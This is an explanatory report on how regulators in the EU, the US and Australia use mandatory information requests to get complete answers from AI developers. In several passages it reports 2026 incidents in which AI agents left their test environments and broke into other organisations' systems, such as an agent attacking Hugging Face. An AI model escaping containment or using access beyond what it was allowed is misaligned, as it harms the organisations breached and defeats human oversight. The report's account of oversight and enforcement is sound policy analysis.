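# Mandatory information requests to AI developers, and how regulators get complete answers

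## What a sector-wide information request is

Most of the evidence on how a company tested, secured and monitored an AI model is held by that company. Outsiders can test a released model and publish its failures, but they cannot read the company's test logs or security reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, states that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test, evaluate and monitor emerging risks. Outside assessments of whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks are also scarce, partly because developers publish little and no standard external audit exists.

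The gap is wider for models that a company uses only internally. Regulators can learn about a released product from user reports, press coverage and independent research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model in purely internal use produces no such signals. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. Voluntary cooperation fills the gap unevenly. As of May 2026, the European Commission had held four to five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without agreeing on access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

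Even a regulator that gets a full reply from one firm cannot tell from it whether that firm's practice is usual. If a developer replies that outside experts tested its newest model for two weeks before release, two weeks may be generous or the shortest period in the industry. Published safety frameworks give little help because they differ so much. Among those tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, xAI based its risk thresholds on public benchmark scores, NVIDIA graded models on a five-point scale, and Meta committed to withholding any model it rated "high" risk. An official who read only one of these frameworks could not tell which of its features were unique to that company.

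An information request is a regulator's written demand that a firm answer set questions or hand over documents by a date. The firm must comply unless the regulator says the request is voluntary. A sector-wide request goes to all or most of the relevant firms in a sector, with the same or closely matched questions. A complete answer covers every part of the question for the whole period, product range and corporate group asked about. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, sent its first such requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The US Federal Trade Commission has sent similar orders to companies that run chatbots.

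### Four tools that resemble it

Under a standing duty to report, a firm files the same kind of information at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone asks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two 2025 laws on the most capable AI models, both call for quarterly summaries of internal use. The regulator does not need to know when to ask, but the reports are limited to what lawmakers chose in advance. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines which changes to a system require an update between quarters, and that firms file summaries of risk without the underlying evaluation data. A regulator with the necessary power can request that data at any time.

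An incident report is triggered by an event, and the deadline for filing is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Each report covers one incident as seen by the firm concerned. Together, the reports don't show how many incidents occurred, because a firm that files nothing may have had no incidents or may have noticed none. The Commission faced this problem in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that firms had filed their reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

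A regulator can send a sector-wide request without suspecting any particular recipient, whereas an investigation of one firm rests on a suspicion about that firm and can end in a finding against it. However, the answers to a sector-wide request may give the regulator reason to suspect a firm. After the agent escapes, the Commission sent further information requests only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both, but a Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

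The voluntary questionnaire most closely resembles a sector-wide request, and the letters US Senator Mark Warner sent to AI companies in 2023 are an early example. On 26 April, Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the chief executives of ten companies: OpenAI, Scale AI, Meta, Google, Apple, Stability AI, Midjourney, Anthropic, Percipient.ai and Microsoft. He asked each company 16 questions and requested answers by 26 May. The full text, published in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023), covers security strategy, limits on third-party access, outside testing, documentation of training data, defences against malicious prompts and the handling of past incidents. Regulators were still asking about several of these subjects three years later.

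Warner cited no legal power to compel answers, however, and named no penalty for not responding. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it intended to respond in "due course"; several other recipients did not immediately comment. He asked whether each company could "describe how your company has handled past security incidents", but did not specify a period or define an incident, so a company could fairly have answered with one well-chosen example. In August 2023 he wrote again, to companies that had joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments and to some that had not, including Apple and Mistral AI. He asked the signatories to go further and the others what steps they planned to take, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2023).

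Asking more precise questions does not ensure that every company responds. Researchers asked developers to report on 100 precisely described indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Developers had four weeks to respond, with up to two more on request. Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI submitted no report, so the researchers had to assemble their entries from public sources. A company that does not respond may lack staff time rather than have something to hide, but the survey is still left describing the practices of companies that were willing to respond.

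### The life of a request in six steps

A regulator starts with a legal basis, which also limits what it may ask. For AI developers in the European Union, that basis is Article 91 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission may ask a provider, meaning a firm that develops a general-purpose AI model or has it developed and places it on the market, for documentation that the Act already requires it to draw up. It may also ask for any additional information necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for faulty answers. The stated purpose helps the recipient judge whether a question is within the Commission's powers. Without a clear specification, the regulator would struggle to show afterwards that something was missing. The AI Office may also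 hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request, and can use it to find out what records exist before drafting any questions.

The regulator must next choose the recipients, which can be difficult. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of 2025, officials could request code, data and even a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), but Kwon and Casper observe that they would already have to know which companies to approach. New York's law helps by requiring developers to register, although the register identifies the companies and not the systems they run internally. The choice of recipients also depends on the subject. In an online-safety case of December 2026, the Commission sent requests about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual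 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The recipients were services through which people find such apps, not the apps' makers.

The regulator then writes the questions. The answers are comparable only if every recipient understands terms such as "external test" or "incident" the same way and reports on the same period. Not every recipient has to get the same questions. Mätzler reports that in August 2026 the AI Office added some for providers whose models the Act classes as carrying systemic risk.

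To answer a request, a large developer has to collect facts from its evaluation, security and product teams and then decide who may release them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* allowed four weeks to accommodate this work. Under Article 91, the persons authorised to represent the firm must supply the information. Lawyers may send it on the firm's behalf, but the firm stays fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

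Officials can then check each answer against the firm's public documents, its incident reports and other recipients' answers. This exposes contradictions but will not catch a false account that is internally consistent. For that, officials need their own evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and may request access to it, including its source code. It is less clear whether the capacity to do this exists. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November 2026 open letter in which three civil society groups argued that the EU AI Act's most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations. The groups urged the EU to build the means to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

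In the last step, the regulator may accept the answer, ask further questions, evaluate the model, open an investigation or impose a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the provider and give the provider a chance to respond before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice may later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

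### What a regulator gains by asking every firm

Bank supervisors compared firms in this way well before AI regulators did. In late 2009 the US Federal Reserve began what it called a horizontal review of incentive pay at 25 large, complex banking organisations. According to the Federal Reserve (2011), one aim was to learn how practices varied across firms and types of employee, but the more important aim was to help each bank carry out new guidance. It required every bank to develop its own pay scheme under supervision, rather than prescribing a single one. The parallel with AI is loose, because bank supervisors examine firms directly, whereas a regulator that relies on written requests sees only what recipients send back. But the reason for asking every firm is the same, because officials who know the range of practice can compare each firm's answer with it.

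A baseline lets the regulator spot outliers. If eight of ten developers let outside testers examine a model with its safeguards switched off, the regulator knows to question the other two next. Unusually good answers deserve the same attention as bad ones. A developer that reports no security incidents in a year when its competitors each report several may have better defences than they do, or weaker monitoring.

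Asking everyone also spreads the burden, since each recipient faces the same questions and deadline, and a candid firm need not fear that it alone has disclosed its weaknesses. The same hundred questions are still a heavier burden for a firm of fifty people than for one of five thousand. Asking everyone has some political value too. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, as Bloomberg notes, and that charge is harder to sustain when the questions go to every large developer than when they go to two American ones, although it does not disappear, because so many of the leading developers are American.

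Officials can learn some facts only by comparing developers' answers. For example, if ten developers each name the outside company they hire to test their models, seven might name the same one. Each of those arrangements is sensible on its own, but by comparing the answers, officials learn that most of the sector depends on one tester and that all seven developers share the gaps in its testing.

An entire sector can do something badly, so a common baseline is not a standard. Under a recent change at the Federal Reserve, examiners are to measure banks in horizontal reviews against supervisory expectations instead of "best practices" within the peer group, and are to run such reviews only when the benefits outweigh the costs, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve overhauls its approach to supervision*. This caution applies more strongly to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found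 that developers' safety frameworks do not yet fully match international risk-management standards and typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power. The typical answer from AI developers shows what they currently do, and the regulator has to decide separately whether that is good enough.

### Missing, false, misleading and unknown

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider either for failing to comply with a request or for replying with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". An invented example shows how the three faults in a reply differ. A regulator asks how often an AI agent left its test environment in the past year, counting every model the corporate group has developed. The true figure is six, with two cases involving released models and four involving unreleased ones.

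An incomplete answer leaves out a required part. For example, the developer accurately describes the two cases with released models and says that it is reporting only on released models, but gives nothing on the rest. An incorrect answer is false, such as a statement that there were two cases across the whole group. A misleading answer is literally true but likely to deceive. For example, a hurried reader will take "no customer of our released products suffered harm from an agent leaving its test environment" to mean that nothing happened.

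An answer can have more than one of these faults. A reply of "two", without saying which models it covers, is the wrong answer to the question, omits four cases and gives a false impression of the developer's record. Because the Act lists all three faults, officials do not have to establish which one fits best.

Sometimes the developer does not know the answer. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Virkkunen said in November 2026 that companies at times seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. The regulator then lacks the facts even though the company has concealed nothing. The Commission may fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, so a developer that searched its logs carefully and missed one escape is in a better position than one that wrote "none" without looking. Article 101 does not define how thorough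 the search must be.

A regulator can recover a missing part of an answer by asking again and can disprove a false statement with other evidence, but it cannot obtain a record that the firm never kept. It can instead treat "we do not know" as a finding about the firm's monitoring and require the firm to start keeping the logs.

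## The European Union's power and its first use

The European Commission could not use its power under Article 91 of the AI Act until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests that month. By early December it had received replies and asked two of the firms further questions.

### Article 91, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 lets the Commission ask for documentation that the provider must already have drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model and requires, among other things, a technical record of how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models. Because these documents should already exist, a provider cannot easily claim that it needs months to produce them.

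A provider can dispute whether the Commission needs the additional information it requests. If officials asked for the names of everyone who had worked on a model, the provider could reasonably ask which duty the names would help them assess. Its objection would be weaker if they asked how many employees could copy the model's weights, because Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to protect those models against theft and intrusion.

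Under paragraph 2, the AI Office decides whether to hold a structured dialogue before requesting information, so a provider cannot refuse to answer because no dialogue took place. Since August 2025 the AI Office has also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with providers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and the binding powers as an option when talking is not enough.

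Paragraph 3 allows the Commission to send a request when the scientific panel asks for one. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel's 60 independent experts warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on classifying and evaluating models. The panel must give reasons, the information must be necessary and proportionate for its work, and the Commission still decides whether to send the request. As the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, at least one third of the members, or 20 if every seat is full, must authorise a request for information. The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, which is a formal warning about a model. A minority of the experts can therefore seek information about a model before most of the panel is convinced that it is dangerous.

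Paragraph 4 requires every request to include a deadline but sets no minimum time for replying. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, contains the rules on deadlines. A provider that needs longer must ask before the deadline passes and give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. Except in exceptional circumstances, the provider must reply electronically with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law regulates. If the file does not open, the Commission treats it as never received, but must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

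Under paragraph 5, the provider is responsible for its answer, no matter how many people worked on it or which of them made a mistake. At a large developer, one person may have run a test, another written the description of it and a third approved the reply.

### Simple requests and decisions for AI systems

Article 91 covers only AI models, which the Act treats as separate from the AI systems, such as chatbots, that use them. The AI Office also supervises some AI systems. According to a law firm's note published by Mondaq, these are systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, the AI Office can make either a simple request or a request by formal decision.

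A firm does not have to answer a simple request, but if it does, the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading information. A firm that received ten questions in a simple request could therefore answer three truthfully and leave the other seven blank. When the AI Office makes the request by decision, the fines also cover incomplete information, so under Article 91 the Commission could fine the provider for the same reply.

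Every request under Article 91 binds the recipient. Officials who want to explore a subject informally before settling on precise questions can use a dialogue instead, but a provider that joins one has no set questions to answer and no deadline.

In one respect the AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems than over models. During an inspection under Article 75a, it can interview people and visit the provider's premises, neither of which Article 91 allows. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model could fall under both regimes at once and receive a binding request about how it tested the model and a simple request about how the chatbot treats its users.

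### Which providers and models the power covers

The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose AI model as one that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act applies to any firm that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the firm is based, so American and Chinese companies were among those questioned in 2026.

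Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train its model. It must also keep technical documentation, although the Act exempts many open-source models from that duty. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, evaluate the models, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and their physical infrastructure, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among those risks. The Commission may also designate a model as carrying systemic risk after an alert from the scientific panel, based on criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset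 and the number of registered users.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, Virkkunen said that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. EUbusiness reports that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, a provider could reply that the documentation for a model released in June 2025 is not yet due, but would have to produce it for one released that September.

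The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that describes one way of meeting the duties. The Commission states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Signing does not exempt a firm from information requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes, and both received requests.

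Signing the Code changes the standard against which officials can check an answer, for example on outside testing. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate very capable models and to carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. It does not require outsiders to do this work, although Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges developers to have external experts test such models. The commitment to independent external evaluation, with some exceptions, is in the Code. A signatory that used no outside testers would have to explain why it departed from that commitment or which exception it relied on, whereas a firm that never signed could argue that its own staff had done everything Article 55 requires.

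### The requests of August 2026

The Commission was already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers began. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

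The first binding requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to the law firm's note on Mondaq. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn about enforcing the Act that weekend, according to an AFP report published by Boursorama, so the later date may be when the requests were announced. On Tuesday 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than thirty firms. Thomas Regnier, its digital spokesperson, told journalists that the requests covered the safety and security of models and copyright, but the Commission did not name the recipients or say where they were based.

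The safety requests covered security, testing by outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. On security, the AI Office asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

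Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent guidance on good external testing with the requests, because evaluating these models now takes great expertise and enough time, as reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The guidance makes ten firms more likely to mean the same thing by "external evaluation", but firms can also learn from it what the AI Office hopes to read. A firm whose testers had a few days with a model may be tempted to describe the work in the language of the guidance, so the dates and the number of testers will be more useful to officials than the description.

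The copyright requests went to a different group of firms, which Mondaq reports had not yet published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal compliance dialogues with the AI Office. They had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and supply the missing summaries. Because officials chose these firms for what they had failed to publish, their answers cannot show what a typical developer does. The safety requests, which went to the firms with the most advanced models, come closer to a sector-wide request.

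The reported numbers of recipients also vary. Virkkunen said that about 10 firms received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24. The AFP report and dpa (2026), the German news agency, both give a total of more than 30, which is compatible with her figures if she was rounding. The note on Mondaq contradicts her account by giving more than 30 firms for the copyright set alone, and may have confused the total with the copyright figure. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* counts more than 30 requests rather than firms, so the number of firms would be lower than the number of requests if some received both sets. The evidence best supports about 10 firms for safety, about 20 for copyright and slightly more than 30 altogether.

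Six weeks later, in an interview published on 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients, dpa reported. Without a full list, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office asked every large developer, and so cannot judge how good a baseline the answers will give it.

### The replies and the questions about escaped agents

Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO. The Commission has not published the answers or said how complete they were. The Commission has limited staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher quoted by ZDFheute, said the office needed many more people and much more technical expertise.

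Meanwhile, more incidents were becoming known. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. Virkkunen told the panel about incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. Punto Informatico reported that the AI Office had acted on the panel's advice in sending its requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but the 9 October meeting cannot have prompted those requests because the AI Office had sent them about six weeks earlier.

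In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the escapes. Virkkunen told ECO that she wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. The Commission also wanted to know which models had behaved this way. Bloomberg reported that the Commission had also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission asked because, as Virkkunen admitted, it lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press.

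Her admission suggests that the August questions left a gap. A developer could describe its security measures, outside testers and monitoring fully and accurately without saying how often an agent had escaped. Asking each company for its total number of escapes makes it check its records. That total will still be too low if the records do not show every escape.

The date of the Commission's first request about the incidents is less certain. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two companies as under investigation over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarised the article as saying that the AI Office had sent requests about the two summer incidents after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that the Commission had "reached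 out" to both companies in October. Virkkunen, speaking in Lisbon during the week of the Web Summit technology conference, said that the specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November.

The November date has the best support, because it comes from a named official describing her own institution's work. The October reports are harder to interpret. In her Dublin speech of 14 October, which Euronews covered, Virkkunen listed the same three subjects as in August and named no company, as Constantin notes. Euronews may therefore have been describing the August requests in light of the incidents. Bloomberg's wording fits either an informal approach or a written request. The Commission may well have asked in both October and November. Virkkunen called the November questions "more questions", which could mean in addition to those asked in August or to those asked in October.

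The announced follow-up also covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Virkkunen told ECO that other companies had had incidents too, and she had already mentioned Google DeepMind and Meta to the panel. Exact totals from two companies would not give the Commission the overall view that she said it lacked. The Commission may have questioned the others without announcing it, or it may have started with the two most serious known cases and planned to extend the questions later. If it did neither, a developer that disclosed its incidents early has had to answer more questions than one that kept quiet, which gives the next developer a reason to delay disclosure.

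### How proceedings open and close

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that people familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said officials were still assessing the companies' replies, which is consistent with the report because officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected the case to concern a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing.

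Some news reports had already announced an EU investigation in October. These reports and the spokesperson's statement differ partly in vocabulary. The recitals of the European Commission's implementing regulation, which explain its purpose, use "investigations" for work the Commission does before it opens proceedings. In that sense, officials were investigating OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as they questioned the companies about possible breaches. Opening proceedings is a separate, formal step, and the statement indicates that the Commission had not taken it by 4 December.

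The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) entered into force on 10 August 2026. Article 5 allows the Commission to open proceedings against a provider when it is considering a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. The article sets no threshold of evidence, and opening proceedings is not a finding that the provider broke the law. The Commission can also request information or evaluate a model without opening proceedings, so a provider cannot refuse to answer a request on the ground that none are open.

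If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

In an ordinary case, the provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission can set a longer period, but 21 days is a short time for a large developer to answer a case that officials may have spent months preparing. The response can be no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of supporting evidence. It must be correct, complete and not misleading, and the Commission can disregard anything that arrives late.

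Once the provider has received the preliminary findings, it can also see the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can then normally read the Commission's whole file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal documents, provided that they keep it confidential. If officials used nine other developers' answers to show that a tenth had fallen behind its competitors, the tenth developer's outside advisers might be able to read those answers. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold all or part of a document if the likely harm to the firm that supplied it outweighs the document's importance for the defence.

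The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case, and ZDFheute reports that the procedure usually takes months or even years. If the Commission finds no grounds for a decision under Article 101, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the provider's model, that company can comment before the Commission closes the case.

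The Commission may reopen a closed case if the provider breaks binding commitments, if the measures the Commission requested do not work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It may also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Suppose a developer reports two escapes, the Commission closes the case on the basis of that figure, and a former employee later produces logs that show six. The Commission can then reopen the case and consider a fine for the false answer.

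The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct, or from the day it ends if it is continuing or repeated. Any step in the investigation restarts the five years, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue. If a developer gave a false answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until 1 October 2031 to fine it. A further request about the matter on 1 October 2029 would extend the period to 1 October 2034. The Commission would lose the power to fine the developer in October 2036, ten years after the answer, however many requests it made, unless court proceedings had suspended the time limit.

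## Powers used in the United States, Australia and Britain

The United States, Australia and Britain have no national law like Article 91 that lets a regulator question developers of general-purpose AI models about safety and security. Regulators there question AI companies under consumer protection, competition and online safety laws, which limit what they can ask about. For example, a regulator may be entitled to detailed answers about how a chatbot treats children but have no power to ask the same company who can copy its model's weights.

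### American studies under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act allows the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to order a company to file a written report answering specific questions about its business, conduct and management. The FTC describes this as a power to conduct "wide-ranging studies that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". Unlike in an investigation, the FTC does not need to suspect any recipient of breaking the law. The order is still binding, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. A study usually ends in a staff report, but the FTC can open an investigation if the answers justify one.

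The FTC began its first study of generative AI companies in January 2024, when it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in the two developers, and outsiders knew little about the terms. Because the FTC questioned both sides of each deal, it could compare their accounts.

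FTC staff published their report in January 2025, about a year after the orders. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to equity or a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had committed to spending much of the investment on their partners' computing services. Staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud company sensitive technical information that its competitors lacked. The study concerned competition and revealed little about how any of the five companies tested or secured a model.

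The second study deals more directly with safety. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies that offer chatbots to consumers: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC said it wanted to know how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from the time people spend with a chatbot, how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to respond and required a company official to swear to the answers.

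The FTC does not appear to have published findings from its chatbot study as of early December 2026, almost fifteen months after it sent the orders. Its earlier study of social media and video streaming companies took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024. Chatbots may change too quickly for that timetable. Character.AI, the companion service run by Character Technologies, has already ended chat for Australian users under 18, so an account of the product as it stood in September 2025 would be partly out of date.

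When the report appears, it may not identify which company did what, because the FTC publishes confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. A parent could read that four of seven companies tested their chatbots for child safety and still not know whether the company behind their child's chatbot was one of them.

### Why the FTC asks so few companies

The Paperwork Reduction Act helps explain why both groups were small. It generally requires a federal agency to get clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The agency must publish its plan and accept comments for 60 days, then submit the questions for clearance and allow another 30 days for comments. This process takes months and lets companies argue against the questions before they have to answer any.

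The Act exempts investigations of specific companies but expressly covers general investigations of an entire industry. An agency can avoid the clearance process by limiting a study to nine companies or fewer. The FTC's social media study had nine recipients.

This threshold makes a sector-wide request difficult. The AI Office sent its safety questions to about ten companies in August 2026, by Virkkunen's count, and an American agency would probably have needed clearance to do the same. The FTC also has to choose which companies within a group to address. Under its order, recipients were not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries or affiliates, but had to provide any they already held. This may be why Instagram, which Meta owns, received its own order. As a result, the seven orders reached only six corporate groups, and chatbot makers such as Microsoft and Anthropic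 received none.

### The demands of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A civil investigative demand is a subpoena-like order for documents, answers or testimony in an investigation of possible law-breaking. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

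The FTC needs marketing materials in a demand about escaped AI agents because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers but has no general power over unsafe AI. In a deception case, officials compare what a company told its customers with its own records. If a developer advertised that its agents could not leave their test environments but its incident log recorded three escapes, the contradiction could support a case even if the escapes alone would not.

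The FTC is gathering these documents ahead of possible litigation, so the two companies have more reason for caution than the recipients of the chatbot orders. With only two recipients, the FTC also can't compare companies as widely as it could in a study. Curi reported that the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. If these include outside evaluators that test models, the evaluators' records could help officials check the developers' accounts.

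Reports about testimony are less consistent. According to Curi, the FTC planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products. CBS News described this as testimony before Congress, which is probably a mistake, because witnesses under a civil investigative demand testify to FTC investigators. Later in October, Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that officials had confirmed demands for testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The article relies partly on other outlets' reporting and doesn't name the executives or the other companies, so it is weaker evidence than the spokesperson's confirmation of the subpoenas.

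### A federal reporting duty that never took effect

The US government once planned to collect some of this information routinely. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report quarterly if they were training, or planned to train within six months, an AI model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is a thousand times the figure in the European Commission's guidelines for a general-purpose model. The proposal also covered companies with very large computing clusters, and the bureau expected it to apply to no more than 15 companies.

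A company that reported such work would have received questions from the bureau and had 30 days to answer them. The questions would have covered its training plans, its physical and digital security, the results of adversarial testing and who held the model's weights. The AI Office asked about much of this in August 2026, almost two years later.

The bureau based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalised the proposal.

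No regular federal report appears to have replaced it. On 6 October 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* noted that the United States had no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, although members of Congress had introduced a bill to create one. That same week the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and remedy them, according to Curi. Curi mentions no statute behind the mandate and no penalty for ignoring it. Even if the mandate is binding, it applies only after an incident, whereas the Commerce Department would have asked about security and testing every quarter.

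### Australia's transparency notices

Australia's national online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), uses transparency notices to order online services to report on how they meet the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which are steps the government expects services to take to protect users. eSafety can publish the answers and name the companies that gave them. Its *Responses to transparency notices* explains that the regulator can demand a single report under section 56 of the Online Safety Act or regular reports under section 49.

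Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) points out that the Expectations are not binding, but a company must answer a notice about them or face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety. A company can therefore admit that it employs no moderators without risking a fine under the Expectations for that alone. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an honest answer may reveal a breach that the Commission can punish. The Australian arrangement should make candour easier, but only up to a point, because eSafety also enforces separate industry codes and standards, and it uses what it learns from the notices to do so.

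Regular reports also let eSafety follow the same companies over time. In an example from outside AI, it ordered eight technology platforms in 2024 to report every six months on child sexual exploitation. The first report set a baseline. By the third, eSafety credited Google and Snap with taking steps to detect known abuse material, but found that companies still failed to use available tools to recognise the scripts of sexual blackmailers, according to Dawn's *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech response*.

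### What four companion services answered

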